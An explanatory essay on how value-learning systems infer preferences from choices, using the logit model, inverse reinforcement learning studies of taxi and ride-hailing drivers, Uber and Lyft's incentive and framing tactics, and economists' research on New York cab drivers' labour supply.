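# Learning people's values from choices that a platform has influenced

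## How a system infers values from choices

A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants from what the person does. Route planners and recommender systems often contain one, as do several methods for training AI models on human feedback. This approach is attractive because people find it hard to state their values in full, while companies already hold large records of their choices. Many of those records come from ride-hailing apps, online shops and video services, and the companies that run these platforms also set the prices, bonuses, defaults and recommendations that people respond to. The records therefore reflect both what people wanted and what the companies wanted them to do.

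Suppose a driver for a ride-hailing app logs off at seven in the evening instead of taking more trips. Presumably, she preferred going home at that moment to driving another hour at the pay she expected. But an observer can't tell why from this choice alone. She may have been tired, expected a quiet evening, or just finished the last trip that counted towards a bonus, and each explanation leads to a different prediction about what she will do tomorrow.

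### From a choice to a reward function

Economists call what the observer has learned a revealed preference, meaning a preference that an observer ascribes to a person based on what she chose from the available options. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but they kept the method of inferring preferences from choices. In its simplest version, option X is at least as good as option Y for a person if she chooses X from a set of options that also contains Y. The driver went home when she could have driven, so going home is at least as good for her as driving.

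People's choices can depend on which options they are offered. The encyclopedia describes a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home, but who leaves in a hurry on the next visit, when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. No fixed ranking of tea, cocaine and going home yields both choices. The guest's choices still make sense, because the friend decided what to offer and the guest learned something about him from the second offer.

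People's beliefs also make it hard to infer their values from their choices. If a driver logs off because she wrongly thinks the evening rush has ended, her choice has little to do with how she ranks money against rest. What a person does depends on what she expects to happen as well as on what she wants. Philosophers who think preferences are states of mind use this point to argue against those who think preferences are only patterns in choice. If a value learner has data only on the log-off, it has to make assumptions about both what the driver expected and what she wanted.

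A ranking of two options on one evening is also of little use the next evening, when the fares and the driver's tiredness will differ. Value learners therefore usually aim at a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number that estimates how much the person values it. The driver's reward function might add points for each dollar earned and subtract points for each hour already worked. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy (its rule for acting in each situation) or its observed behaviour. In practice, this means estimating the reward function under which the behaviour would be good or near-optimal.

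But a great many reward functions pass that test. Even a function that gives zero to everything passes, because to a driver who cares about nothing, logging off is as good as any other action. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this problem central to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and suggested choosing the function that most sharply separates what the agent did from the alternatives. Later methods choose differently, but all of them must add some assumption that the behaviour itself does not supply.

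### The logit choice model

People are also inconsistent. On two evenings that look identical in the record, the same driver may stay out once and go home once. A choice model deals with this by linking a person's values to the probability of each choice. The usual one is the logit model, in which P(a) is proportional to exp(β·u(a)), or in full:

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b))

Here a is one of the options, P(a) is the probability that the person chooses it, and u(a) is its value to her, which the reward function supplies. Because exp is the exponential function, each extra unit of value multiplies an option's weight by a constant factor. The sum in the denominator runs over every available option b and makes the probabilities add up to one. β is zero or positive and expresses how reliably the person picks the better option.

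Suppose another hour on the road is worth $3 more to the driver than an hour at home, after counting pay, fuel and tiredness. Then u can be set to 3 for staying and 0 for logging off. If β is 0.5 per dollar, the weights are exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48 and exp(0) = 1, so she stays with probability 4.48/5.48, or about 82%. That probability would be 50% if β were 0 and more than 99% if β were 2.

The value learner reverses this calculation. She stays on 82 evenings out of 100, so it takes the logarithm of the odds (82 to 18, giving about 1.5), divides by an assumed β of 0.5 and infers that the hour is worth $3 to her. With a β of 0.25, it would have inferred $6. The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value, so separating the two requires an assumption or an outside measure such as money. The result is also the same whether she stayed because she likes the work or because the company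 had added a bonus to the hour.

Several fields use this formula under different names. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls it the Boltzmann distribution, which becomes the multinomial logit when the options form a discrete set and the Bradley-Terry model when they come in pairs. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), β represents how rational the person is, and a wide range of human behaviour counts as approximately reward-maximising choice from an explicit or implicit set of options. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses the formula, but cautions that it describes someone who does not reliably optimise and does not in itself describe someone who is still learning. To model a learner, the paper adds the assumption that the person's estimates of reward approach the true values over time. Modelling a driver in her first month,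 who does not yet know which hours pay, would seem to require this assumption.

The logit model also has a property that matters a good deal on platforms, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) and the wider literature call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this rule, the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. The guest with the tea breaks it. As long as u depends on the option alone, the standard choice model assumes that the make-up of the list doesn't change how a person regards the things on it.

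### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

None of this did much harm in the study that made the approach popular. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They cut the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They represented the road network as about 300,000 road segments with 900,000 possible moves between them. They then described each route with 22 counts, which covered the miles driven on each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind.

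The learner had to find a weight for each count, starting from the requirement that the model match the observed totals. The companion paper *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. For the same starting points and destinations, a good model's routes should have the same totals on average. But an unrealistic model could also meet this requirement, by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and drives in circles for 136 miles on that trip. The principle of maximum entropy excludes such a model by selecting, from all the probability distributions over routes that match the totals, the one that is otherwise as evenly spread as possible. This adds no assumptions beyond what the totals require.

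The resulting distribution is the logit model again, with whole routes as the options. The probability of a route is proportional to exp(θ·f), where f is the route's list of feature counts and θ is the list of weights. There is no separate β because the weights absorb it. Fitting lowers the weights of features that appear too often in the model's routes and raises the weights of those that appear too seldom, until the model's totals match the observed ones.

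The model learned a single set of penalties for all 25 drivers, covering features such as turns and miles of local road. The researchers expressed these penalties in seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. Each new road segment added 1.4 seconds, which counted against routes made up of many short streets. On trips that the researchers had held back, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest road. This useful but modest improvement suggests that cab drivers care about something besides speed.

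Predicting the drivers' routes did not require knowing who had designed their incentives. The learner took the start and end of each trip as given and modeled only the route between them. Pay was not among the 22 features. When Ziebart and colleagues surveyed the drivers on what influenced their routes, accidents scored highest, followed by construction, time of day, sporting events and the weather, and none of these seems to reflect anyone's interest in which route a cab takes. A taxi meter is itself an incentive, and the learned costs may well contain a trace of the fare schedule. But a fare schedule that stays the same from trip to trip does not make predictions under that schedule less accurate, and no one was changing it to get a particular driver onto a particular street.

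The method also guarantees nothing beyond prediction. Ziebart and colleagues point out that once the totals match, the model performs as well as the drivers did, whatever the drivers' true reward weights, provided that their true reward depends linearly on the same features. That is a strength for route planning, but a model can reproduce behaviour very well with the wrong weights, so its weights may not reflect what drivers value.

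*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) extends this line of work to hundreds of millions of road states and recorded trips, and reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide. Unlike the Pittsburgh researchers, Google also suggests routes to drivers. Any company that does this has to consider whether a driver took a road because she liked it or because her phone suggested it.

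### When the choice has a designer

In Pittsburgh, the assumption that no one with a stake in the choice had arranged its circumstances held well enough. It fails on a platform because a company or team, the designer, sets the payments, displays and recommendations to pursue its own objective. Suppose the driver who used to log off at seven now stays until eight. The designer could have caused this in three ways, and we cannot tell which from the log-off time alone.

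The platform may have changed the payoff. An incentive is a payment or penalty that changes what an option is worth, such as surge pay when ride requests outrun the available drivers, or a lump sum for completing a set number of trips. The driver wants the same things as before and is responding sensibly to a better offer. A learner that ignores the offer will infer that she has come to like evening work. Shops have the same problem with coupons. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) models customers who rate a product more highly after a discount, which leads the platform to misjudge the quality of what it sells.

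The designer may instead have left the pay alone and changed how the platform presented the options. Framing covers defaults, prompts and wording. For example, *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers* (Truth on the Market, 2017) quotes a case in which a driver tried to log off and Uber's app displayed a message that he was $10 short of $330. Exposure covers which options the platform showed and in what position. In the logit model, exposure changes which options are summed in the denominator, while framing changes the probabilities even though the options and payoffs stay the same. Neither would therefore appear in a complete log of payments. Some psychologists go further and hold that people construct their overall preferences as they choose, influenced by how the question is put, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. If they are right,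 there may be no unframed preference for the learner to find.

Or the driver's preferences may have changed. After months of chasing bonuses, she may have come to enjoy the last hour even without a bonus or a prompt. This preference shift changes the function u itself in the formula. A learner that now infers that she likes evening work would be right about her current preferences but wrong about those she had when she signed up. It could not determine from her recent choices alone whether the platform contributed to the change.

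To correct for an incentive, the learner needs a record of what the designer offered, and to correct for framing or exposure, it needs a record of what was on the screen. To correct for a preference shift, it needs a record from before the influence began, and even then someone must decide whether the person's earlier or later preferences should count.

Three parties are involved: the person who chooses, the designer who arranges the choice, and the learner who interprets it. What the learner knows about the arrangement depends on whether it is also the designer. A learner outside the company may see what people did without seeing what the company offered them. For such settings, *DIML* (2026) tries to reconstruct the unknown incentive scheme from the behaviour of the people subject to it. According to the paper, earlier work had mostly inferred preferences or designed new incentives. In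 *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026), the platform is both designer and learner. It suggests prices, bids or routes and learns about its users' utilities from whether they comply.

In *A Joint Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Learning Model for Drivers' Behavioral Prediction*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2020) applied inverse reinforcement learning to the same decision that this section's driver faced. They studied 58,160 drivers in one city between March and July 2018, all working for the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, where most of the researchers also worked. At each idle moment a driver could keep working or log off, and logging off had a reward of zero, as in the numerical case above. The system estimated a separate set of weights for each driver from income, working hours, experience and other features. Its inputs included DiDi's finance records, which listed the incentives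 the company had paid. DiDi's dispatching also determined whether a driver who kept working would get a trip, and Wu and colleagues found the chance of getting one so hard to estimate that they chose a method that did not need it.

Adding the learned preferences lowered the error in forecasts of drivers' behaviour by 13% on average, and DiDi put the system into production. If the system forecasts that a driver will complete fewer orders over the next 30 days, the company can design an incentive specifically for him, to "increase his willingness to work". Any later estimate of his preferences would then be based partly on when he logged off under an incentive that the earlier estimate had prompted.

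## How Uber and Lyft steer drivers' choices

DiDi could act on its forecasts only because it could change what drivers did. Uber and Lyft, the two main ride-hailing companies in the United States, have tried many ways to do this, from extra pay to the wording of a button. The best-known account is Noam Scheiber's *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons*, an investigation that The New York Times published in April 2017. Both apps have changed since then, so drivers today don't always see what Scheiber found.

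### Why the companies steer

Uber and Lyft treat their drivers as independent contractors. This keeps labour costs down, but it also means the companies cannot order drivers to work on Friday night or wait outside a stadium, and must persuade them instead.

Uber and Lyft also want more drivers on the road than the drivers themselves do. Riders want a car within a few minutes, which requires idle drivers nearby. Idle drivers cost the company little because it generally pays by the trip. Suppose riders in one district request 20 trips an hour and each trip pays the driver $12. Ten drivers would then average $24 an hour. If the company persuades five more to join them, the average falls to $16, while pickups get faster and the company takes its cut of at least as many trips. The company and its drivers still share some interests, since neither gains when riders give up on the service.

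Lyft's *The driver's guide to bonuses* tells drivers that bonuses can help them decide "when, where, and how much to drive". A value learner would use those same decisions to infer what drivers want.

Uber spokesman Michael Amodeo told Scheiber that the company shows drivers where demand is high and gives them incentives to drive more, but that the decision whether to drive is "100 percent theirs". Drivers can indeed stop whenever they like, but they make that decision while seeing Uber's offers and messages.

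*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) gives the closest look at what drivers saw. Rosenblat and Stark followed five online forums for Uber drivers over nine months, collected about 1,350 posts, messages and other items, and interviewed seven drivers at length. They acknowledge that people who post on such forums may have stronger opinions or worse luck than other drivers. Because drivers posted screenshots, the study is a much better guide to what Uber sent them than to how many felt a given way, which it measures poorly.

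### Surge pricing

The most familiar way to steer drivers is surge pricing, which raises fares in a busy area and usually raises drivers' pay too. Uber calls this "an incentive for drivers" and argues that without it riders would wait longer or get no ride.

Drivers use a coloured map to decide whether to cross town for a surge, but the map is a less reliable guide to pay than it looks. Rosenblat and Stark found that Uber based surge on the passenger's location, not the driver's. A driver could enter a zone marked at 3.5 times the normal fare and then receive a request at 1.5 times from the area next door. Sometimes enough drivers drove to a surge to end the shortage, and the extra pay disappeared. On the forums, the standard advice to newcomers was not to chase surges. Luis P., an Uber driver in Houston, described the same disappointment in Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), which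 draws on interviews from 2021 to 2023.

This makes it hard to tell how much it took to get the driver to cross town. An observer who uses the advertised 3.5 will overestimate it, since she may have learned to expect less than the map shows. He may underestimate it if he uses the 1.5 she received, since she may have hoped for more.

Uber also discouraged drivers from holding out for a surge. In September 2014, a support representative told one driver that a passenger had accused him of cancelling a trip to wait for higher fares, and that more complaints could lead to deactivation, Uber's word for suspending or removing a driver. Drivers would therefore have declined some of the ordinary trips in the record if they could have done so without risking deactivation.

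Uber has also changed the form of surge pay, which it used to calculate by multiplying the fare. *Driver surge pricing*, the research behind the newer method of adding a sum, concludes that multiplying was not incentive compatible, so drivers could earn more by turning down some trips than by accepting them all. Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) told Californian drivers that a dollar amount such as +$3 would replace multipliers such as 2x. According to Uber's *How surge pricing works*, drivers now see a multiplier, an added amount or a total fare including surge, depending on the city.

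Red has had different meanings on Uber's maps for drivers. On the map that Rosenblat and Stark reproduced, it marked surging demand. In October 2025, Uber (2025) announced a new heatmap for drivers across the United States, on which red marks the places with the shortest recent waits for a trip and purple marks surge. Yet in August 2026 Uber was still describing surge areas that ran from light orange to dark red. A driver who heads for a red area may want higher pay or a shorter wait, and an observer would have to know which map she had to tell the difference.

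Lyft's closest equivalent in 2026 is Flash Turbo, which marks busy areas on the map. A driver who enters one gets a bonus on her next ride, and she keeps it even if the ride takes her out of the area.

### Forecasts that look like surge

Scheiber also reported a map prompt that directed drivers to areas where they had a "higher chance" of getting a ride. It resembled the surge display, but drivers who followed it would not necessarily get a higher fare.

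Rosenblat and Stark had already found this kind of overlap in Uber's messages. Many of the messages were guesses about the coming weekend, but Uber often described them in the same language as surge, which reflected riders' current requests. In one email, Uber told drivers in New Orleans that it expected high demand from the weekend's events. The driver who posted the email commented, in capitals, that it should surge. When another driver asked why Uber had promised the biggest night of the year when everything was dead, a support representative replied that forecasts based on past years' data would never be completely accurate.

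These messages changed what drivers expected to earn, so they did more than reword an offer. They were not incentives either, because Uber paid nothing extra, so they fit neither of the two simple cases.

Uber is now more careful about this, at least in Britain. DM News' *Uber launches new ‘Rides Heatmap’ to help UK drivers find busy areas* reports that the colours on the British map mark areas where estimated hourly earnings over the past 28 days were above the city's median. A notice in the app warns that the map "doesn't guarantee trips, earnings, or wait times".

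### Quests, boosts and streaks

Uber pays drivers lump sums, called quest bonuses or Quests, for completing a set number of trips. It offered Cindy L., a driver in San Francisco whom Human Rights Watch interviewed, an extra $150 for 50 trips in four days, $205 for 60 or $270 for 70. This averages between $3 and $3.86 per trip, but Uber pays the bonus only if the driver reaches the target. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Quests Are Changing*, a post on a trade blog for drivers, warns readers not to fall one trip short, because then they get nothing. For a driver who chose the highest target and has finished 69 trips, the next trip is worth its fare plus $270, while the one after that is worth only its fare.

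Near a deadline, a driver may accept rides they would otherwise decline. Daniel T., who drives in Orange County, California, told Human Rights Watch that he takes rides with pickups 10 to 20 minutes away when a Quest is about to expire. The best figures come from a delivery worker. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, offered Mae D. $600 for completing 250 deliveries in two months. To get the bonus, she accepted jobs that lost her money, including a 60-mile round trip for $10. Human Rights Watch calculated from her records that she made $14.04 an hour after car expenses with the bonus and $8.50 without it. Anyone who saw her deliveries but not the bonus would conclude that she was willing to work for $8.50 an hour.

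Uber has since replaced the number of trips required for a Quest with an earnings goal, a change that *Quest Goals* (Giles, 2024) announced in June 2024. A short trip used to count as much as a long one, so drivers in a hurry had reason to prefer short trips. Now trips with higher fares count for more, so a driver could have switched from short trips to long ones that month without any change in what she likes. Giles adds that a banner above the menu of goals shows drivers what they earned last week, to help them choose. The goal is an incentive, but the banner is framing, because it makes last week's earnings the natural point of comparison.

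It is unclear how widely the new rule applies. In August 2026, Uber's *Driver Promotions* still described Quests by trip count, such as $100 for 30 trips over three days. The page also lists Boost+, which pays extra for trips that begin in a marked zone during a set period. Uber's *How and why do drivers earn extra?* explains that the company bases promotions on forecasts of demand and driver numbers, usually to prevent an expected shortage.

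Lyft's version of the Quest is the Ride Challenge. Lyft's *Tools to take your drive further* invites drivers to pick the exact number of rides they want to complete, and a bigger goal earns a bigger bonus per ride. The rising rate pushes a driver to pick a higher number than she would at a flat rate, so her goal may overstate how much she wants to work.

Streak bonuses go further, because drivers must give up some of their choices to earn them. The Rideshare Guy's *Lyft Ride Streak Bonuses and Uber Consecutive Trips Boost* gives the example of $12 for three trips in a row without logging off, cancelling or declining a request. Lyft has added a 15-minute pause that does not break the streak. Uber's hourly guarantees of 2015 had similar terms. Participating drivers typically had to accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour and stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour. In return,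 Uber promised a minimum such as $22 an hour, and paid nothing extra if fares alone reached it. Rosenblat and Stark describe the result as shift work in practice.

Average bonus pay for rideshare drivers rose to $317.65 in the last quarter of 2025, from $238.97 a year earlier, according to Gridwise (2026), a company that sells data on gig work. This was the highest in more than three years, but it is only about $24 a week. We can learn little from this average about the drivers who chase bonuses. The Rideshare Guy estimates that promotions may make up as much as 40% of these drivers' income on one platform.

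### Prompts at the log-off button

Early on New Year's Day 2016, Josh Streeter, who drove for Uber around Tampa, tried to log off when he was $10 short of earning $330. Under the headline "Make it to $330", Uber asked whether he was sure he wanted to go offline and showed him two buttons, "Go offline" and "Keep driving", with "Keep driving" already highlighted.

Uber had not improved the offer. Another $10 was worth the same to Streeter whether it brought his total to $330 or to $326. The prompt was framing that relied on income targeting, the habit of stopping for the day only after earning a set sum. Streeter didn't need to have a target of his own, because Uber supplied one. If enough drivers kept going until they reached the figure on the screen, a learner could easily conclude that drivers set their own targets, when Uber had picked the numbers.

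Rosenblat and Stark found an earlier version that also asked drivers whether they were sure, but then told them, below the surge icon, that demand was very high in their area. A driver could reasonably treat that as information about her pay for the next hour, though many drivers suspected Uber of exaggerating. Others kept driving, some despite being very tired. UXP2's *Uber*, an entry in a collection of manipulative designs, classifies the earnings prompt as nagging, obstruction and interface interference, the last because of the highlighted button.

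There is no good evidence that Uber still uses the earnings prompt. Neither Uber's nor Lyft's 2026 guide to bonuses mentions one, though a company probably wouldn't advertise it there. The Rideshare Guy's *How Behavioral Scientists Help Gamify the Driver Rideshare Experience*, an undated post, describes progress bars, preselected challenges and notices to complete five more rides as part of the current apps. Those notices at least refer to a bonus that the driver will receive.

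### Lyft's test of gains and losses

Framing rarely appears on its own, since most messages to drivers come with some change in pay or in what they know. Lyft came close to isolating it in a 2013 experiment, also reported by Scheiber. Drivers could then sign up for shifts in advance, and Lyft had hired consultants to find out how to get more of them to choose busy hours. Lyft showed one group of inexperienced drivers how much more they would make, about $15 an hour, by moving from a slow time such as Tuesday morning to a busy one such as Friday night. It showed a second group how much they were losing by staying with the slow time.

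The loss version did more to increase the number of busy hours drivers scheduled. Economists attribute results like this to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes a gain of the same size. Kristen Berman, one of the consultants, explained the experiment in a 2014 talk and said Lyft had decided not to use the loss version. Scheiber took this as a sign that Lyft set stricter limits on itself than Uber did. He doesn't report how large the difference between the groups was.

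The direction alone is a problem for the logit model. Friday paid $15 more than Tuesday in both groups, so a model in which value depends only on the shift predicts the same choices in both. To fit the data, the learner would have to infer that the second group cared more about money or Friday nights, when the main difference between the groups was a message from Lyft.

In a later test, Lyft worked with Irrational Labs, a behavioural-science consultancy, on messages about Women+ Connect, a feature that matches women and non-binary drivers with women and non-binary riders more often. The message that produced the most new sign-ups raised them by 173%, according to Irrational Labs' *Doubling New Engagement With Lyft’s Women+ Connect Feature*, but a different message led to the most hours of driving. Lyft would have drawn different conclusions about what appealed to drivers depending on which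 of the two it measured.

### Encouragement, badges and status

New Uber drivers could once earn a signing bonus by completing 25 rides, but many left before they got there. In some cities, Uber began congratulating drivers on being almost halfway. Scheiber reported that Uber's data scientists had already found that drivers were much less likely to quit once they had passed 25 rides. The bonus was an incentive and the congratulations were framing. A driver who finished her 25th ride in those cities had received both, so we can't tell from her record which of them kept her driving.

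Badges cost Uber even less, since they came with no money. Drivers could earn "Excellent Service", with a picture of a diamond, or "Entertaining Drive", with a pair of Groucho Marx glasses. A driver who worked to earn one may have valued the recognition, which would make it a real part of what she wanted, or she may just have liked completing the set.

Status on the platforms now brings material benefits. In October 2025, Uber announced that a new version of its rewards programme, Uber Pro, would begin in March 2026 with Blue, Gold, Platinum and Diamond tiers. Drivers at Gold and above would earn more on most trips. According to its Hong Kong page, Uber bases status on points and ratings over three months and gives extra points for trips during selected hours. Lyft gives drivers in its higher tiers extra filters for choosing rides. These tiers are delayed incentives. A driver who works an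 unpleasant hour in January may be doing it for the pay and privileges she will have in April, so her pay for that hour would not explain her choice.

### Forward dispatch and hidden destinations

In 2017, both companies used forward dispatch, which sends a driver her next request before she has dropped off her current passenger. Riders waited less, because the nearest driver was often about to finish a trip. Drivers spent less time idle and unpaid, as they had asked, but they also stayed on the road considerably longer during busy periods. Scheiber compared the feature to Netflix, where the next episode starts unless the viewer stops it.

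Forward dispatch encourages drivers to keep working in two ways. Less waiting means more pay per hour, which is an ordinary reason to continue. The feature also changes the default, because drivers no longer automatically get a gap between passengers, when they might naturally go home. After drivers complained that they couldn't take a break, Uber added a button to pause new requests, but the queue resumed once they went back online and took another ride. The companies' side said that psychological effects were "icing on the cake". This is plausible for forward dispatch, which would be useful even if it had no effect on drivers' self-control, but much less so for the $330 prompt, which had no other function. Uber's October 2025 announcements do not mention forward dispatch.

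Drivers also had to accept trips without knowing the destination or the fare. In Rosenblat and Stark's study, they had about 15 seconds to respond to a request. Jason, who drove in Raleigh, said he might drive 15 minutes to take someone half a mile. In Savannah, a trip at the minimum fare of $5 left the driver with at most $3.20 before expenses. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that hiding the destination can prevent drivers from refusing passengers who are going to certain neighbourhoods, but it also prevents them from refusing unprofitable trips. Uber also expected drivers to accept 80% or 90% of requests.

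This is a matter of exposure, because Jason accepted the trip without knowing that it was only half a mile. His acceptance doesn't show that he preferred a half-mile trip to waiting for a better one, but a learner that matches it to the trip he got will infer that he did.

Uber has since lifted much of this restriction, in stages. In May 2021, it limited advance details of fare and destination in California to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. It reported that pickup times had risen by 56% and that this limit had reduced the problem in tests. A driver who had accepted only four then had a reason to take a poor trip, since it would let her see these details for the next ones. In February 2022, Uber began introducing upfront fares, a pay system that shows drivers a ride's destination and pay before they accept. In October 2025, it announced an offer card with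 more detail about extra stops and more time to decide. An acceptance is now much better evidence of which trips a driver will take and for how much, and Uber can use that evidence when it sets her pay.

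## What drivers' responses show about pay, targets and habit

The trips a driver accepts show which work she will take once she is on the road. Her decision to stop for the day reflects a broader trade-off between more pay and everything else she could do with her evening. Economists have studied that decision since the 1990s, first among New York taxi drivers and later among platform drivers. They still disagree about how far drivers respond to pay and how far they work towards a daily earnings target. This matters for a value learner because the two accounts predict opposite responses to a well-paid day.

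### Two ways to respond to a good day

In the standard economic account of labour supply, a driver works more when pay is temporarily high and rests when it is low. This prediction depends on the rise being temporary, because a permanent rise also makes her richer, and she may use some of the extra money to take more time off. A driver who follows income targeting does the opposite. If her target is $200, she works 10 hours at $20 an hour but only 8 at $25.

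Economists compare the two using the elasticity of labour supply, roughly the percentage change in hours for each 1% change in hourly pay. It is positive in the ordinary account and −1 for a strict target earner. In the example, the logarithm of hours changes by ln(8/10) = −0.223 and the logarithm of pay by ln(25/20) = 0.223, so the elasticity is −0.223/0.223 = −1.

Targeting wastes good days. The driver in the example earns $400 for 18 hours of work over the two days. If she worked 8 hours on the poor day and 10 on the good one, she would earn $410 for the same 18 hours. The usual explanation for doing otherwise is loss aversion, which also explained the result of Lyft's experiment on busy shifts. The driver treats anything short of her target as a loss. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, puts this into a simple model, where Y is the day's income, T the target and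 C(h) the burden of working h hours:

U = (1 + α)(Y − T) − C(h) if Y is below T

U = (1 − α)(Y − T) − C(h) if Y is at or above T

If α is 0.2, each dollar is worth 1.2 to her until she reaches T and 0.8 after that. The burden of each extra hour grows as the day goes on. When pay is very low, she stops before reaching T, and when it is very high, she keeps working past T even though each dollar is then worth only 0.8. In between, another hour is worth working at 1.2 per dollar but not at 0.8, so she stops exactly at T. Her elasticity is −1 only in this middle range of wages. If α is zero, the kink at T disappears and the model becomes the ordinary one.

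The reward function from the first section gives points for each dollar earned and deducts points for hours already worked, but it has no kink at an income target. A learner using this function could fit a target earner's early finish on a good day only if her dislike of driving rose and fell with the fares.

### The hours of New York cab drivers

Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) started the dispute with *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, which used three sets of handwritten trip sheets. The largest set covered 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers, and the smallest covered 70 shifts by 13 drivers. Simple regressions of hours on hourly earnings gave elasticities between −0.62 and −0.19. After a correction for errors in the records, the two larger sets gave elasticities between −1.31 and −0.93, close to the −1 that strict targeting implies, while the estimate from the smallest set was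 not distinguishable from zero. The elasticity averaged about −1 among inexperienced drivers.

The correction was necessary because Camerer and colleagues calculated hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by its hours. Suppose a driver works 10 hours for $200, but his trip sheet shows only 8. He then appears to have worked a short day at $25 an hour, as a target earner would. A mistake on one driver's sheet doesn't affect what the others earn, so the researchers used other drivers' earnings on the same date to predict each driver's hourly pay. Farber worries about this method because their samples contained few other drivers on any given day.

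The city's taxi regulator had since required every cab to carry a device that logged each trip, so Farber could draw a random sample of 8,802 drivers, with 5,047,343 shifts between 2009 and 2013. Drivers who did not own a cab typically leased one for 12 hours at a fixed fee and kept all the fares, which the city set. No company was adjusting drivers' pay from hour to hour to keep them on the road, so these records are largely free of the influences that Uber and Lyft exert.

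A simple regression that compared each driver only with himself gave an elasticity of −0.10. When Farber predicted hourly pay from the earnings of a separate random group of drivers, the elasticity became 0.59, which means that a rise from $20 to $25 an hour would turn a 10-hour day into one of about 11.4 hours. The elasticity was 0.37 for day shifts and 0.63 for night shifts. This difference fits the ordinary account, because day drivers often have to hand the cab over at a fixed time, whereas night drivers can decide when to stop based on how the evening is going. If drivers had been working to targets, that freedom should have made the elasticity more negative at night. These estimates concern responses to good and bad days. For two lasting fare increases, in 1996 and 2004, Farber cites an elasticity of −0.2.

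A defender of targeting can reply that drivers adjust their targets to what they expect to earn, as Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006. A driver who expects to earn more on a Friday night than on a Monday would then aim higher on Friday, and only unexpectedly high pay could send him home early. Farber found that about seven-eighths of the variation in average hourly earnings was predictable from things like the hour, the day and the fare schedule. Targets that adjust to expectations can therefore explain little of the general pattern of drivers' hours, though they could still explain how drivers respond to the unpredictable eighth.

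Farber also tested whether drivers target when pay is close to what they expect. In his model, a driver stops exactly at his target only if pay is within a certain band around its expected level. With α at 0.2 and an ordinary elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives a band from about 6% below the expected wage to 8% above it. (His working paper prints a wider band, from −0.15 to +0.12 in logarithms, which the formula does not yield for those values.) About nine days in ten fell within even the narrower band, so targeting should have been easy to see. But the elasticity was 0.38 on the half of days when pay was closest to expectations, within about 1.8%, and 0.58 on the other days. Targeting does predict a lower elasticity when pay is close to expectations, but 0.38 is far from the −1 that would result if drivers stopped exactly at their targets.

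A minority of drivers could still be target earners without this showing in the average, so Farber estimated separate elasticities for nearly 2,500 drivers who had each worked at least 750 day shifts or 750 night shifts. About a quarter of the day drivers and 11% of the night drivers had negative estimates, and some of those must be due to chance. Only about one estimate in a thousand was below −0.5.

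New drivers responded less to pay than experienced ones. Drivers' elasticity rose from about 0.3 in their second week to 0.7 by their third year. Those who quit within 12 shifts had an elasticity of 0.08, compared with more than 0.2 over the first 12 shifts for drivers who stayed longer. Farber found the same growth among drivers who stayed, so these departures do not explain most of the rise. But because the drivers who quit early responded least, a value learner trained on the longest records would learn from the people who respond most to pay.

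New Yorkers have long complained that they can't find a cab when it rains. Farber found about 7% fewer cabs on the street in rainy hours, but drivers weren't leaving because they had reached their income targets early. That explanation is plausible because demand rises in the rain, but drivers earned no more per hour than in dry weather. The remaining cabs had passengers for more of the time, and slower traffic offset the gain. Farber's explanation is that driving in the rain is unpleasant.

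### Deciding after each trip

A driver can decide to stop whenever a passenger gets out, so daily totals are a crude way to study that decision. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber had already modelled the chance that a driver stops after a trip, given how long he has worked and how much he has made that day. Farber concluded that hours mattered much more than income. This fits the ordinary account, in which one good day should have little effect on when a driver stops because it changes his lifetime income very little.

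His follow-up, *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), allowed each driver to have a target and estimated it from when the driver stopped work. Drivers may have had targets, but the same driver's target varied a good deal from day to day, and most shifts ended before he reached it. Targets are hard to infer from stopping times alone because, if a target can change every day, almost any stopping time fits some target, and the estimate is of little use for predicting the next day's target.

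Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalysed the same data in 2011 and came to a different conclusion. They assumed that each driver had an income target and an hours target, both based on what the driver could expect. According to the review in Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri (2023), *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers*, drivers were more influenced by whichever target they reached second. On a surprisingly good day, a driver reaches his income target first and keeps working until he reaches his hours target. On a bad day, he reaches his hours target first and keeps working to make up the money.

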